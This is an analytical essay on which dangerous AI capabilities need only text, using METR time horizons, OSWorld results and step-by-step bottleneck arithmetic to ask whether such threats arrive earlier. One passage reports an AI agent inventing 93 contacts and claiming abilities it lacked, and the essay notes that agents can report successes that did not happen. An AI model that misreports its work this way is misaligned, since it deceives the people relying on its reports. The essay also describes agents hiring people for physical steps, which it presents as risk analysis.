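# Which Dangerous AI Capabilities Need Only Text, and Whether They Arrive First

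## What makes a dangerous capability text-native

A text-native capability is one that a person or machine can exercise entirely by reading and writing text, including computer code and commands. Writing a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password, is text-native, while picking a lock is not because it requires physical action. This matters for AI safety because today's most capable AI systems grew out of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce more of it. Such programs may become able to cause harms that need only text sooner than harms that also need eyes, hands, laboratory supplies or money. If so, we could roughly predict which dangers will arrive first by asking how much of each can be done through text, and prepare for them in that order.

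*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls an ability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Fluent English, for example, is harmless in most hands, but it removes a constraint for fraudsters whose clumsy spelling used to give them away.

### How text becomes action

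On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. Other software has to act on that output. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore treat an acting system as having four parts: the model; the harness, which is the software that feeds the model information and executes its output; the environment in which the actions take effect; and the person or institution that delegates authority. They point out that a strong model may have no authority to act, while a weak one may have broad credentials.

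The simplest way to turn text into action is through a terminal, where a user types commands to a computer and reads its replies. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents (models that work in a loop of action and feedback) on the command line, describes how such commands can edit files, install programs, start services and reach remote machines. The computer also replies in text, whether with printed output, an error message or a code that marks success or failure. The harness passes that reply to the model, which writes the next command. Nothing in the loop needs translating, a property that De Masi (2026) calls representational compatibility in *Terminal Is All You Need*.

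An application programming interface, or API, works in much the same way. A program sends a service a structured request, such as an order to move money from one account to another, and the service checks it, acts on it and returns a structured answer. With a messaging account, the text instead reaches a person, who acts on it by clicking a link, changing a vote or approving a payment. All three routes require somebody to have given the model a login, a key or an account, so a capability can be text-native and still depend on access.

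### Screens, robots and hired hands

An interface is the channel through which a model takes in information and acts. Terminals and APIs are text interfaces. With a screen, the model receives a picture of the display and must find the right button before it can press it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that mouse and keyboard control has the advantage of working on programs that offer no API, but is slower and more brittle. De Masi regarded translating pixels into clicks as the main limit on screen-based agents, though the success rates in that argument came from a 2024 benchmark paper.

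Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, report that the strongest agents now do about as well through a screen as through an API. Current models write the coordinates of a click as ordinary text. The same method works, within limits, for robots. They trained a general vision-language model on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks for a pair of simulated robot arms, and had it write the arms' movements as text. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, against 59% for a model with a special component for motor control. They concede that a humanoid robot, with many more motors, would need a more compact format.

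A capability is text-native only if text suffices as input, text suffices as output, and whatever the output acts on responds to text. All three conditions are needed because even a click or the swing of an arm can be written as text, so a looser definition would cover every capability. A model that writes click coordinates still has to see the screen, and a model that writes arm movements still needs an arm. Speech is a borderline case. Software can transcribe a phone call and read out a reply, but a fraudster who impersonates somebody's daughter also has to sound like her.

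Whether a capability is text-native also depends on whether the task can be done through text, even if people usually do it another way. *CUAWright* (2026) describes an agent that could act only through a terminal, yet outperformed screen-only and mixed agents across six benchmarks that included web, desktop and computer-aided design work, the last of which a human draughtsman would do with a mouse. Much work that looks visual has an underlying file or script, and a model that can access it may not need to see the image.

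Physical work is harder to reach in this way, though agents now have two routes to it. One is to control devices directly: in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common driver layer through which agents could discover and operate programmable devices. The other is to hire people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace whose API lets an agent search for workers, post a task, inspect evidence of completion and release the payment. They cite a preprint that examined 303 tasks on the site and traced 99 of them to channels built for software; the tasks on offer included credential fraud and impersonation. Although hiring means that the attacker no longer has to do the physical work personally, it seems better not to call that step text-native, because a person still performs it and can refuse, bungle it or call the police.

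### The vocabulary of threats

A threat model is a stated actor, a stated harm and the steps that lead from one to the other. For example, a criminal without programming skills extorts money from a hospital by getting into its network, encrypting its files and demanding a ransom. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), spelling this out lets evaluators tell which abilities in a model would signal a higher risk of severe harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that AI companies set thresholds for what their models can do, which covers only the source of risk and leaves out how attackers behave, whom they choose and how the damage comes about. "Text-native" describes individual capabilities rather than whole threats, because a threat usually combines several capabilities, some of them text-native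 and some not. A biological threat, for example, can include both writing a laboratory protocol, which is text-native, and releasing a pathogen, which is not.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Suppose that 20 out of 100 beginners grow a harmless bacterium with a web browser, and 35 out of another 100 do it with a browser and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the first group had no browser, the figure would also include the help a search engine already provides. Authors use the word in different senses, so readers need to know which one an author intends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the British government's AI institute ties the word to harmful tasks and bad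 actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

Autonomy means that a model carries out the steps of a task itself. For example, a coding agent might take a bug report, find the faulty file, edit it, run the tests, read the failure and try again. Zhu and Cai define the term more narrowly, as sustained control in which the system selects and revises its own actions toward a goal under delegated authority. Uplift lets less skilled people attempt an attack, while autonomy lets one person attempt it many times. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for the person alone, the model alone and the two together. These scores would help distinguish uplift from autonomy by showing whether the person adds anything to what the model does alone.

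A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and times them, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses one half. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, that was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not the length of time GPT-5 could work unsupervised. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of similar length. Of those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always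 failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the best-known measure of AI progress is based on work that is largely text-based.

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, a technician who can see that a cell culture is ailing may be unable to explain how they can tell. Someone who has every instruction and ingredient can still fail for lack of this knowledge. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that models can supply some kinds of it, and that models which handle images and sound can help troubleshoot by video during the work.

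### Two meanings of "first"

To ask which danger comes first is to ask two questions at once. Capability arrival is the date when a model can do a step or a task under test conditions. Harm arrival is the date when somebody documents that the capability has caused harm outside a test. A formula from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which Murray and colleagues quote, keeps the two apart:

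P(harm) = P(C) × P(M | C) × P(H | M)

Here C means that the capability exists, M that someone misuses it, and H that harm follows; the vertical bar means "given". When the capability arrives, the first factor becomes one and the other two don't change. A capability that nobody wants to misuse, or that defenders can easily counter, may exist for years without harming anyone.

The number of attempts also matters, and Murray and colleagues include it as a separate factor in their model. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at a fraud that works once in a thousand tries. The first victim should appear within weeks. If one group every ten years attempts an attack that works once in ten tries, the average wait is a century, even though each attempt is a hundred times as likely to succeed. Cheap, repeatable crimes will therefore tend to appear first in any record of harms, even if models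 became capable of all the crimes on the same day.

Capability arrival and harm arrival are both hard to date. Testers can date capability arrival too late if they give a model poor supporting software. Bengio and colleagues note reports that outsiders with better software got stronger cyber performance from some models than pre-release tests had found. Testers can also date it too early if the test questions leaked into the training data. Harm arrival is hard to date because harm is hard to attribute to AI. Most evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues say rarely show with confidence that AI made the difference.

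### The hypothesis and how it could fail

The hypothesis is that the more of a threat is carried out through text, the earlier it arrives. It predicts the order of arrival but no particular dates. It makes separate predictions for when capabilities arrive and when harms arrive, so it could be right about one and wrong about the other. A fair test has to label each step of a threat by what it needs before anyone looks up when the harm occurred. Otherwise, it is too easy to label a threat text-native because it came early.

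CSIS comes closest to stating the hypothesis in print. It argues that cyber threats are materialising faster than others because their environment is "digitally native" and because AI development rewards skills that are easy to validate. These are separate causes, and the hypothesis could fail if something other than the interface sets the pace. Aggarwal and Welleck's account of how screen-based agents caught up suggests that something else might. Software can report the exact position of every button, which provides training examples in bulk, and developers built practice environments that automatically check whether a task has succeeded. Neither advantage depends on text. If ease of checking is the real cause, hacking should come early because a break-in either works or does not, and persuasion, which is just as textual, could lag because a changed mind is hard to measure. Ranking capabilities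 by whether they need only text might still work for a while, for the wrong reason, but it would mislead once developers learned to check some physical task easily.

The hypothesis also fails if one step outside text blocks all the rest, because the hardest single step would then matter much more than the share of text. A plot with nine written steps and one that requires a live virus can't be carried out until someone has the virus. CSIS makes the same point about nuclear weapons, where a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge.

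Finally, a harm that is not text-native could come first. Making sexual images of real people without their consent requires an image generator, and cloning a voice requires audio. If such harms appear in the record before the purely textual ones, the predicted order is wrong.

Four domains differ enough in how much they depend on text to make a test possible. Cyber offence means attacking computer systems to steal, spy, disrupt or extort. The attacker's tools and the target are both largely software, so an attacker can do most of the work by typing commands. Persuasion means trying to change what people believe by communicating with them, and it shades into manipulation when they do not fully realise what is happening. Words may be enough to persuade someone in a single conversation, but persuading a population also requires an audience.

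Biological protocol design means writing step-by-step laboratory instructions for making or altering an organism or a toxin. The instructions are text, but following them takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Financial manipulation and fraud covers moving market prices by deceit and tricking people or firms out of money. Trading orders and scam messages are text, but a manipulator needs capital and a trading account, and a fraudster needs a way to receive the money.

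## Testing whether text-based skills arrive earlier

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examined whether the trend METR had found in software held for other kinds of work. It compared nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with published scores), including science questions, mathematics contests, programming, computer use and self-driving. The models it covers are now old, and it addresses only when capabilities arrive. It is still a useful test of whether text-based skills arrive earlier because it puts them on the same scale as other skills at one date.

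### How METR compared the domains

METR assumed that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. For a task that a lucky guess can't solve, the model's chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6 and the horizon is one hour, the model has a 77% chance of succeeding on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 35% on a two-hour task. For multiple-choice tests, METR added a term to account for guessing.

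Almost all the scores came from other people's tests. Where a leaderboard broke its scores down by task or difficulty, METR fitted both h and β to those scores. Many leaderboards gave only one overall percentage, which can't determine two unknowns, so METR set β to 0.6, the average from its own software tasks, and solved for the horizon h that would produce the published score. When METR checked this method on its own tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two.

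The human times were rougher. For one set of programming problems, Thomas Kwa of METR used the times he remembered from practising for job interviews. For OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in desktop programs, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations and adjusted them upwards because people had failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

In science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task, and by that measure the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. The Tesla data came from surveys and tracking apps, and METR thought that Waymo,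 which does not publish comparable figures, was probably far ahead.

Questions about videos did not fit the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Length predicted difficulty so poorly that METR did not calculate a horizon. These scores weaken the case for a simple rule that visual skills come late, since a model already old in 2025 did fairly well on long videos.

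A ratio between horizons can be converted into a delay. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, which would take about 23 months at four months per doubling. This agrees with METR's estimate of about two years. At the same pace, gaps of 40-fold and 100-fold would take 21 and 27 months. The delay depends heavily on the assumed pace. At seven months per doubling, METR's longer-run figure for software, a 50-fold gap would take more than three years to cross.

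If both kinds of skill keep doubling at the same pace, the ratio stays the same and computer use trails by a constant delay. A computer-use horizon of two minutes in March 2025 would then reach 100 minutes in early 2027.

### Does text explain the gap?

Skill at written problems came first, then computer use, then driving. This order appears to support the hypothesis, but results on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, fit it less well. WebArena agents could read a page's underlying structure as text, while OSWorld agents worked from images. If the difficulty lay in interpreting images, WebArena should have been much easier. Yet METR estimated that time horizons on both benchmarks were about 50 times shorter than those in other domains.

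This comparison uses only two benchmarks, and METR warned that its OSWorld estimate was especially uncertain. The data could not be used to reliably distinguish a 40-fold gap from a 100-fold one. But whether the interface is text can't fully explain the delay, because WebArena should then have shown little or no gap.

A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could operate a computer in three ways: by writing code and commands, by reading and operating a text description of each program's buttons and fields (the kind that software for disabled users relies on), or by looking at the screen and using a mouse. With GPT-5.4, the agent scored 65.6% on OSWorld using all three and 66.1% without the screen and mouse, a difference within the normal variation between runs. It scored 62.8% when it lacked only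 the text descriptions.

Seeing the screen saved some steps, but an agent that never saw it did just as well overall. OSWorld therefore tests sight less than it appears to. The agent still failed about a third of the tasks when it worked through text alone, so something other than sight limited its performance.

### Rival explanations

One possible explanation is that some tasks are easier to check. Developers now train models partly by letting them attempt a task many times, marking the attempts automatically and reinforcing whatever worked. This takes few resources when a program can mark an answer in seconds, as it can for a sum or code with tests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper by Grid Robotics, cites Jason Wei's "verifier's rule", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

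CSIS attributes the speed of progress in cyber to ease of checking and to a digital setting where models can work directly with terminals and networks. Hacking is both textual and easy to check, and either trait would lead us to expect rapid progress (which a later section examines), so we cannot use cyber to determine which matters more.

The extremes of METR's comparison fit the checking explanation well. Horizons doubled about every three months on a mathematics contest with whole-number answers, but only every 20 months in driving, where a realistic test needs a car and a road. Computer use fits less neatly, because OSWorld also marks its tasks automatically. Evidently developers need thousands of practice tasks, each with its own check, as well as a test that is easy to mark. Software projects often come with tests that their programmers wrote for other reasons, whereas somebody had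 to build practice desktops specially.

A skill can be easy to check without involving text, as with walking in simulated robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes work in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes. It learned quickly because thousands of copies could practise in parallel and the simulator could measure the result. The same method often fails on real robots when the simulated physics is inaccurate, which is one reason why robots in general have not improved as quickly.

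Software tasks also provide evidence, because the scoring method can change while the interface stays the same. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole than when automatic tests score it. For example, an agent might write code that passes every test but that no colleague would accept. If text were all that mattered, the scoring method should make little difference. A sharper test would compare whole domains and include a skill that is textual but hard to check, which METR's comparison did not. Persuasion is the closest to such a skill among the threats considered here.

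A second possible explanation is that text-based skills have more training data. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, OpenAI trained Codex, an early coding model, on code from 54 million public repositories. By contrast, DROID, a set of about 350 hours of robot demonstrations, took 50 people a year to collect. Computer use falls between the two, because people publish their code and essays but seldom a record of their mouse movements. This explanation is hard to separate from the hypothesis, because work done in text produces text that a model can learn from. The share of a task that is textual could therefore predict early arrival quite well even if the interface were not the direct cause.

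Another possible explanation, which METR suggested, is poor tools. METR cited the original OSWorld paper, which found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined. Often the agent had a sound plan but missed the button. Inaccurate clicks can't explain the WebArena results, as METR acknowledged, but tools can fail in other ways.

In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept 55 OSWorld tasks fixed and changed only the format in which a model had to express its actions. One change of format cut Kimi K3's score from 88% to 33% and raised Qwen3.8 Flash Next's from 29% to 82%. In one failure, the Qwen model wrote a coordinate inside square brackets where the software required a bare number, and the attempt ended before the first click. With METR's assumed slope, a fall like Kimi K3's would make a model's time horizon look about 20 times shorter.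 So unsuitable software could, in principle, produce much of the gap that METR measured. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, was far less sensitive and scored between 84% and 94% in most set-ups.

A last candidate is the number of separate actions. An OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, whereas a coding agent can often write a whole script at once. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time and no mistake can be repaired. The agent then finishes a 30-step task 55% of the time and a 300-step task about once in 400 attempts. Real agents can recover from some errors, so this exaggerates the decline, but it shows how a low error rate per step can produce a high failure rate over a long task. Errors also accumulate when an agent must work through a website page by page, even if it reads each page as text.

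Part of the 50-fold difference may arise because horizons are measured in human time. People are very quick at finding and clicking things, so two minutes at a desktop can involve dozens of small decisions, compared with perhaps only a few in two minutes on a mathematics problem.

Long action sequences and a shortage of practice material seem the most promising of these explanations, because they apply to WebArena as well as to OSWorld. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. If developers can build the missing practice tasks, the delay could be temporary. Events since 2025 give some idea of their progress.

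### The gap in late 2026

The gap has closed on short computer tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results on a corrected version of OSWorld, shows that the best general model working only from the screen scored 44% in July 2025 and 86% in August 2026. People scored about 72% on the original version. An agent that also wrote code reached 90%, so adding a text route now raises the score by only a few points. Progress was slower than Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expected. In 2025 it predicted a score above 85% by the end of that year, but the best verified result by then was 73%, and no system passed 85% until July 2026.

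Agents do worse on long tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails, some of which arrive while the agent is working. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

Most failures had little to do with vision. Agents forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and APIs, but finished only 13% of the tasks. Some failures were visual, or at least a matter of timing. In one booking task, a pop-up kept moving, and the agent clicked where the close button had been.

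Scores rose quickly over the next few months. Wang and colleagues reached 35.2% full completion with Claude Opus 5 and their three-way interface. A leaderboard kept by Steel.dev lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. OpenAI reports a higher score, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes a task, but that figure includes partial credit. Partial completion is useful to someone who can finish the task by hand, but an agent working alone has to complete all of it.

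These scores allow a rough check on the two-year delay. METR's shortcut, treating every task as if it took the median time, gives a computer-use horizon of about 20 minutes in June 2026 and 45 to 65 minutes by the autumn. METR's trend, extended from two minutes in March 2025, predicts about 27 minutes for June and 45 for September. Computer use therefore appears to be keeping roughly to the delay that METR found. It has not obviously caught up with software, where the best measured horizons had passed ten hours by the spring, at least 30 times the June estimate for computer use.

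The calculation is weak evidence, because METR regards its own software measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and human time is only a partial guide to difficulty in OSWorld 2.0. Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But only 11% of the tasks that people could finish in under half an hour were easy for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends from software carry over only partially to computer use.

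Vision also remains less dependable than text, even on questions most people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. That figure partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% contained an image and the researchers had picked questions that at least one model got wrong.

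A fairer comparison separates text questions from image questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. The top nine models did so for 83% to 97% of the text families and 64% to 89% of those with images. The difference was 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model overall, and 46 points for Claude Fable 5.1. Extra reasoning did little to help with visual questions. When the researchers reduced it on Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by 3 on visual ones.

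People showed the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on the visual questions and their lowest on the mathematical ones. This supports the suspicion that measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people makes AI look better at written work. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that AI models had a large visual weakness. It used 2,876 questions that people had shown they could solve, and the best of eight models got 65.6% right when allowed three attempts at each.

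The top five models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, so models can now reliably do a task that requires one look at a picture. They are much less likely to finish a task that requires hundreds of looks without an error. This matters most to an attacker when a mistake is hard to recover from. A fraudster whose agent misreads one website can try another, but an intruder may get only one chance before somebody notices.

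The gap is widest for robots, although general models have begun to narrow it here too. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, GPT-6 Astra completed 22% of the tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated test of robot arms, and beat all 40 specialised systems then on its public leaderboard. An earlier general model had completed less than 1%. On a broader test called RobotWorld, Astra completed 19% of the tasks, but none of the 11 that involved moving a body around.

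Many of these simulations also pause while the model computes its next action. In one navigation test, eight models reached their goals safely in 19.8% of attempts when the simulation paused and in 0.7% when it kept running. A step that requires operating a graphical interface may therefore delay a threat by a couple of years, or hardly at all if the step is short. Physical work can still stop a model that has no human help.

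## Breaking a threat into steps and finding the bottleneck

A physical step can stop one plan and barely slow another. To find out which, an analyst has to take the threat apart, in this order:

1. Fix the actor and the harm.
2. List the steps that lead from one to the other.
3. Label each step by what it needs: text; screen, sight or sound; hands and materials; or access, which means accounts, capital, an audience or authority.
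4. For each step that needs more than text, ask whether a person or a paid service could do it on written instructions.
5. Find the bottleneck, the step that most limits whether, or how fast, the whole plan succeeds.
6. Write down what would change each label.

The procedure works just as well on a harmless plan. Suppose a student wants to hold a loud party in a city park without the licence the council requires. All the hours and probabilities in this example are invented.

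### Actor, harm and steps

"Someone throws an illegal party" is too vague to analyse. The student in this example has a laptop, 200 euros, no online following and no experience running events. The harm is that an hour of amplified music, with at least 100 guests, keeps the neighbours awake.

Murray and colleagues also fix the target and the method. For cyber attacks, they started with 560 combinations of the standard categories of actor, target and method, then narrowed these down by considering past attacks, what was plausible for the actor and where language models would help most.

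One way to list the steps is to start from the harm, ask what must have happened for it to occur, and then ask the same of each answer. Engineers call the result a fault tree. An event tree runs the other way, from an initial event to its possible consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that Meta maps pathways to catastrophe but could identify the individual steps more precisely, and suggests either method for doing so.

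Murray and colleagues stop dividing a threat into steps once an expert could estimate each step's chance of success. They leave out anything the plan could do without, such as a printed poster, and try not to count the same failure twice. If the steps are too narrow, the experts estimating them may each picture a different plan, and their combined estimates may not match any plan that someone could follow.

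For the party, five steps are enough:

| Step | Label | Could somebody else do it on written instructions? | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a park and a free evening | Text | Not needed | The council stops publishing its calendar, so somebody has to go and look |
| Write the invitation and answer replies | Text | Not needed | Guests insist on a phone call |
| Reach several thousand local people | Access | Yes, a popular account could post the invitation for a fee | The student gains a following |
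| Bring speakers and a generator to the park and connect them | Hands and materials | Yes, a hire firm could deliver and install them | The park installs speakers that visitors can book and control online |
| Judge from the sound and the crowd when to change the volume | Screen, sight or sound | Yes, a technician could, though much of the skill is tacit | Sensors report the noise and the size of the crowd as text |

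Each label records the minimum a step requires. A step that needs two different things is better split, so the table lists connecting the speakers and listening to them as separate steps.

### Advice, execution and hired help

In 2025, four AI agents organised a real, quieter gathering in a park. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how the agents, each with its own computer and internet access, set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The models were far weaker than today's, but the places where they got stuck match the labels well.

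The agents wrote the story, the slides and the publicity, and made a sign-up form, but they had more trouble getting a venue. One cost $7,500, and they had no budget. Others required permits or charitable status, according to a model-written summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. The agents also could not talk on the phone, and most of them failed the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. Eventually, a project staff member told them to pick a public park and not to get a permit.

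The physical work was easier to arrange. One agent asked on Twitter for somebody to run the event, and a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, agreed. On 18 June 2025, she read out the slides to 23 people in Dolores Park, San Francisco. The agents had aimed for 100 guests, so attracting an audience was harder for them than finding someone to do the physical work.

An analyst who marked "run the event" as physical and stopped there would have wrongly predicted failure. Analysts make this error of ignoring intermediaries when they rule out a step because a model has no body, without asking who else could do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that a system without direct access to tools can still affect the world through people who act on its output.

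Hiring help can replace the skill a physical step requires. A student who can't wire up a generator then needs money and a willing electrician instead. Help is also easier to get when the job looks ordinary. A hire firm delivers speakers to parks every week and is unlikely to ask questions, but a technician who stays all evening may ask to see the licence.

The opposite error is to treat advice as execution. Even with a flawless plan for placing the speakers, someone still has to place them. People make this error when they draw a conclusion about an event from a graded document. Sienicki and Sienicki write that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

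Agents can make this error about themselves. One of the four agents insisted that it would handle the phone calls, though it had no phone. It also invented a list of 93 contacts, and all four spent four days looking for the list. An assessor should check what happened in the world, because an agent can write that it succeeded when it did not.

More recent agents have also needed human help. In March 2026 an agent called Gaskell emailed a *Guardian* journalist to offer a story about a meetup it was organising in Manchester. *The rapid rise of social gatherings conceived and enacted by LLMs* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the journalist's view that the agent was not "independently capable of throwing a party".

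The San Francisco event also shows that a step's label can change while the models stay the same. The agents planned to have somebody phone a library about a room until a viewer pointed out that they could book it online, so a step that had seemed to need a voice needed only a web form. Labels therefore need a date and a new check whenever a service changes how it takes orders.

### How much faster the whole plan becomes

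Suppose that a plan takes time T and that a share f of that time goes on text. A model makes the text work s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − f)T + fT/s, so the whole plan becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If the party takes 20 hours to organise and 18 of them are reading and writing, then f, the fraction of the time spent on text, is 0.9. A model that makes this work ten times faster cuts the 18 hours to 1.8 and the total to 3.8, so organising the party is 5.3 times faster. If only 6 of the 20 hours are reading and writing, f is 0.3, and the same model cuts the total to 14.6 hours, which is only 1.4 times faster.

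Even if a model wrote instantly, the speedup could not exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 10 for the first party and 1.43 for the second. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work with AI and traces it to Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about how much a computer program gains from extra processors.

The bottleneck can also move. In the plan with 18 hours of text, reading and writing took 90% of the time before the model arrived and take 47% afterwards. Making them ten times faster again would save less than two hours. From then on, the student would gain more from help with transport.

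The formula assumes that steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which uses it to discuss AI in chip design, warns that real workflows are not serial. If the student writes the invitations during the week it takes the speakers to arrive, writing faster does not make the party happen any sooner. But faster writing can help more than the formula suggests if everyone is waiting for the invitations to be written.

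Coordination can also reduce the gain. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured how much faster teams of models finished a job than a single model. Even on tasks that divided easily, the speedup was significantly smaller than Amdahl's law allows. For steps that follow one another, the formula is better read as an upper limit than a forecast.

An actor can also use the time a model saves to make more attempts. A model could write invitations for ten parties in an afternoon, but one set of speakers can serve only one party at a time. The step that limits a single attempt may therefore limit the number of attempts too.

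### How much likelier the whole plan becomes

When every step of a plan has to succeed, the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose the student's two written steps together have a 0.5 chance of success, getting the speakers into place has a 0.1 chance, and everything else is certain. The chance that the party happens is then 0.05.

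If a model raises the chance that the written steps succeed to 0.95, the total chance rises to 0.095. That is almost double, but the party still fails about nine times out of ten, and even perfect writing could not raise the total above 0.1. A friend who raised the chance of getting the speakers from 0.1 to 0.5 would help more, because the total would then be 0.25 without any help from a model.

Counting text steps hides this. Two of the five steps in the table are text, or 40%. Splitting "write the invitation and answer replies" into an invitation, a programme, a reminder and the replies raises that to five of eight, or 63%, without changing anything about the party.

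Economists have found the same problem in forecasts of which jobs AI will replace. Common indices add up how exposed each task in a job is to automation. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that this overstates how many workers AI will displace when the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one badly done task can ruin the product. They argue that displacement depends instead on the structure of the bottlenecks.

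Their model also suggests that the chance of completing the physical step can change, because a worker has more time for the remaining tasks when a machine takes over some of them. A student who no longer writes invitations could spend the week learning to wire a generator. If that raised the chance of getting the speakers working from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance of success would reach 0.19, twice the result of the simple calculation. A test that covers only the written steps would not measure this gain.

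Alternative routes matter even more. If either of two independent routes is enough, with chances p and q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose the student has a 0.1 chance of borrowing and installing the speakers, and can also try to hire them, with a 0.4 chance of success. The chance of completing the step is then 0.46. The party's chance is 0.23 without the model and 0.44 with it, so the model adds 21 percentage points instead of 4.5. Hired help therefore increases the benefit of better writing, and an assessment that ignores it will underestimate the model's contribution as well as the hired workers'.

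Some routes exclude each other, so an actor who takes one can't fall back on another. Murray and colleagues therefore treat these routes separately. For example, if the student applies for a licence and the council refuses, its wardens will know which park to watch, so the student can't easily go ahead without a licence.

Analysts also disagree about what makes a step a bottleneck. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten security experts at Google how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each phase of 13 historical attacks. They called any phase that used at least 10% of an attack's total a bottleneck, so one attack can have several.

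Murray and colleagues prefer probability because it applies to more kinds of risk, though they concede that cost may give a simpler idea of uplift. The two measures can identify different steps as the bottleneck. Asking the only neighbour who owns a generator takes the student five minutes, but the neighbour will probably refuse, whereas writing the invitations may take days but almost always work.

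Each step's probability of success also shows where a model can add little. In their cyber work, Murray and colleagues did not estimate uplift for steps that succeeded more than 85% of the time without AI. Making such a step certain to succeed would raise the whole plan's chance of success by less than a fifth.

### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact chance of completing them all only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all organisers can complete each of two steps. If the steps are independent, a quarter of organisers will complete both, but if the same capable half succeeds at each step, half will. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a shared cause of this kind, such as an attacker's skill, to the model as a separate factor.

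Dependence between steps can also work against the actor. When more people see the student's invitation, the crowd is larger, but a council official is also more likely to see it. An analyst who estimated the chances of "attract 100 guests" and "avoid the wardens" separately would overestimate the chance of pulling off the party.

The error appears when someone multiplies success rates from separate tests that each started afresh. Such tests miss mistakes that surface later, such as a wrong date in an otherwise excellent invitation.

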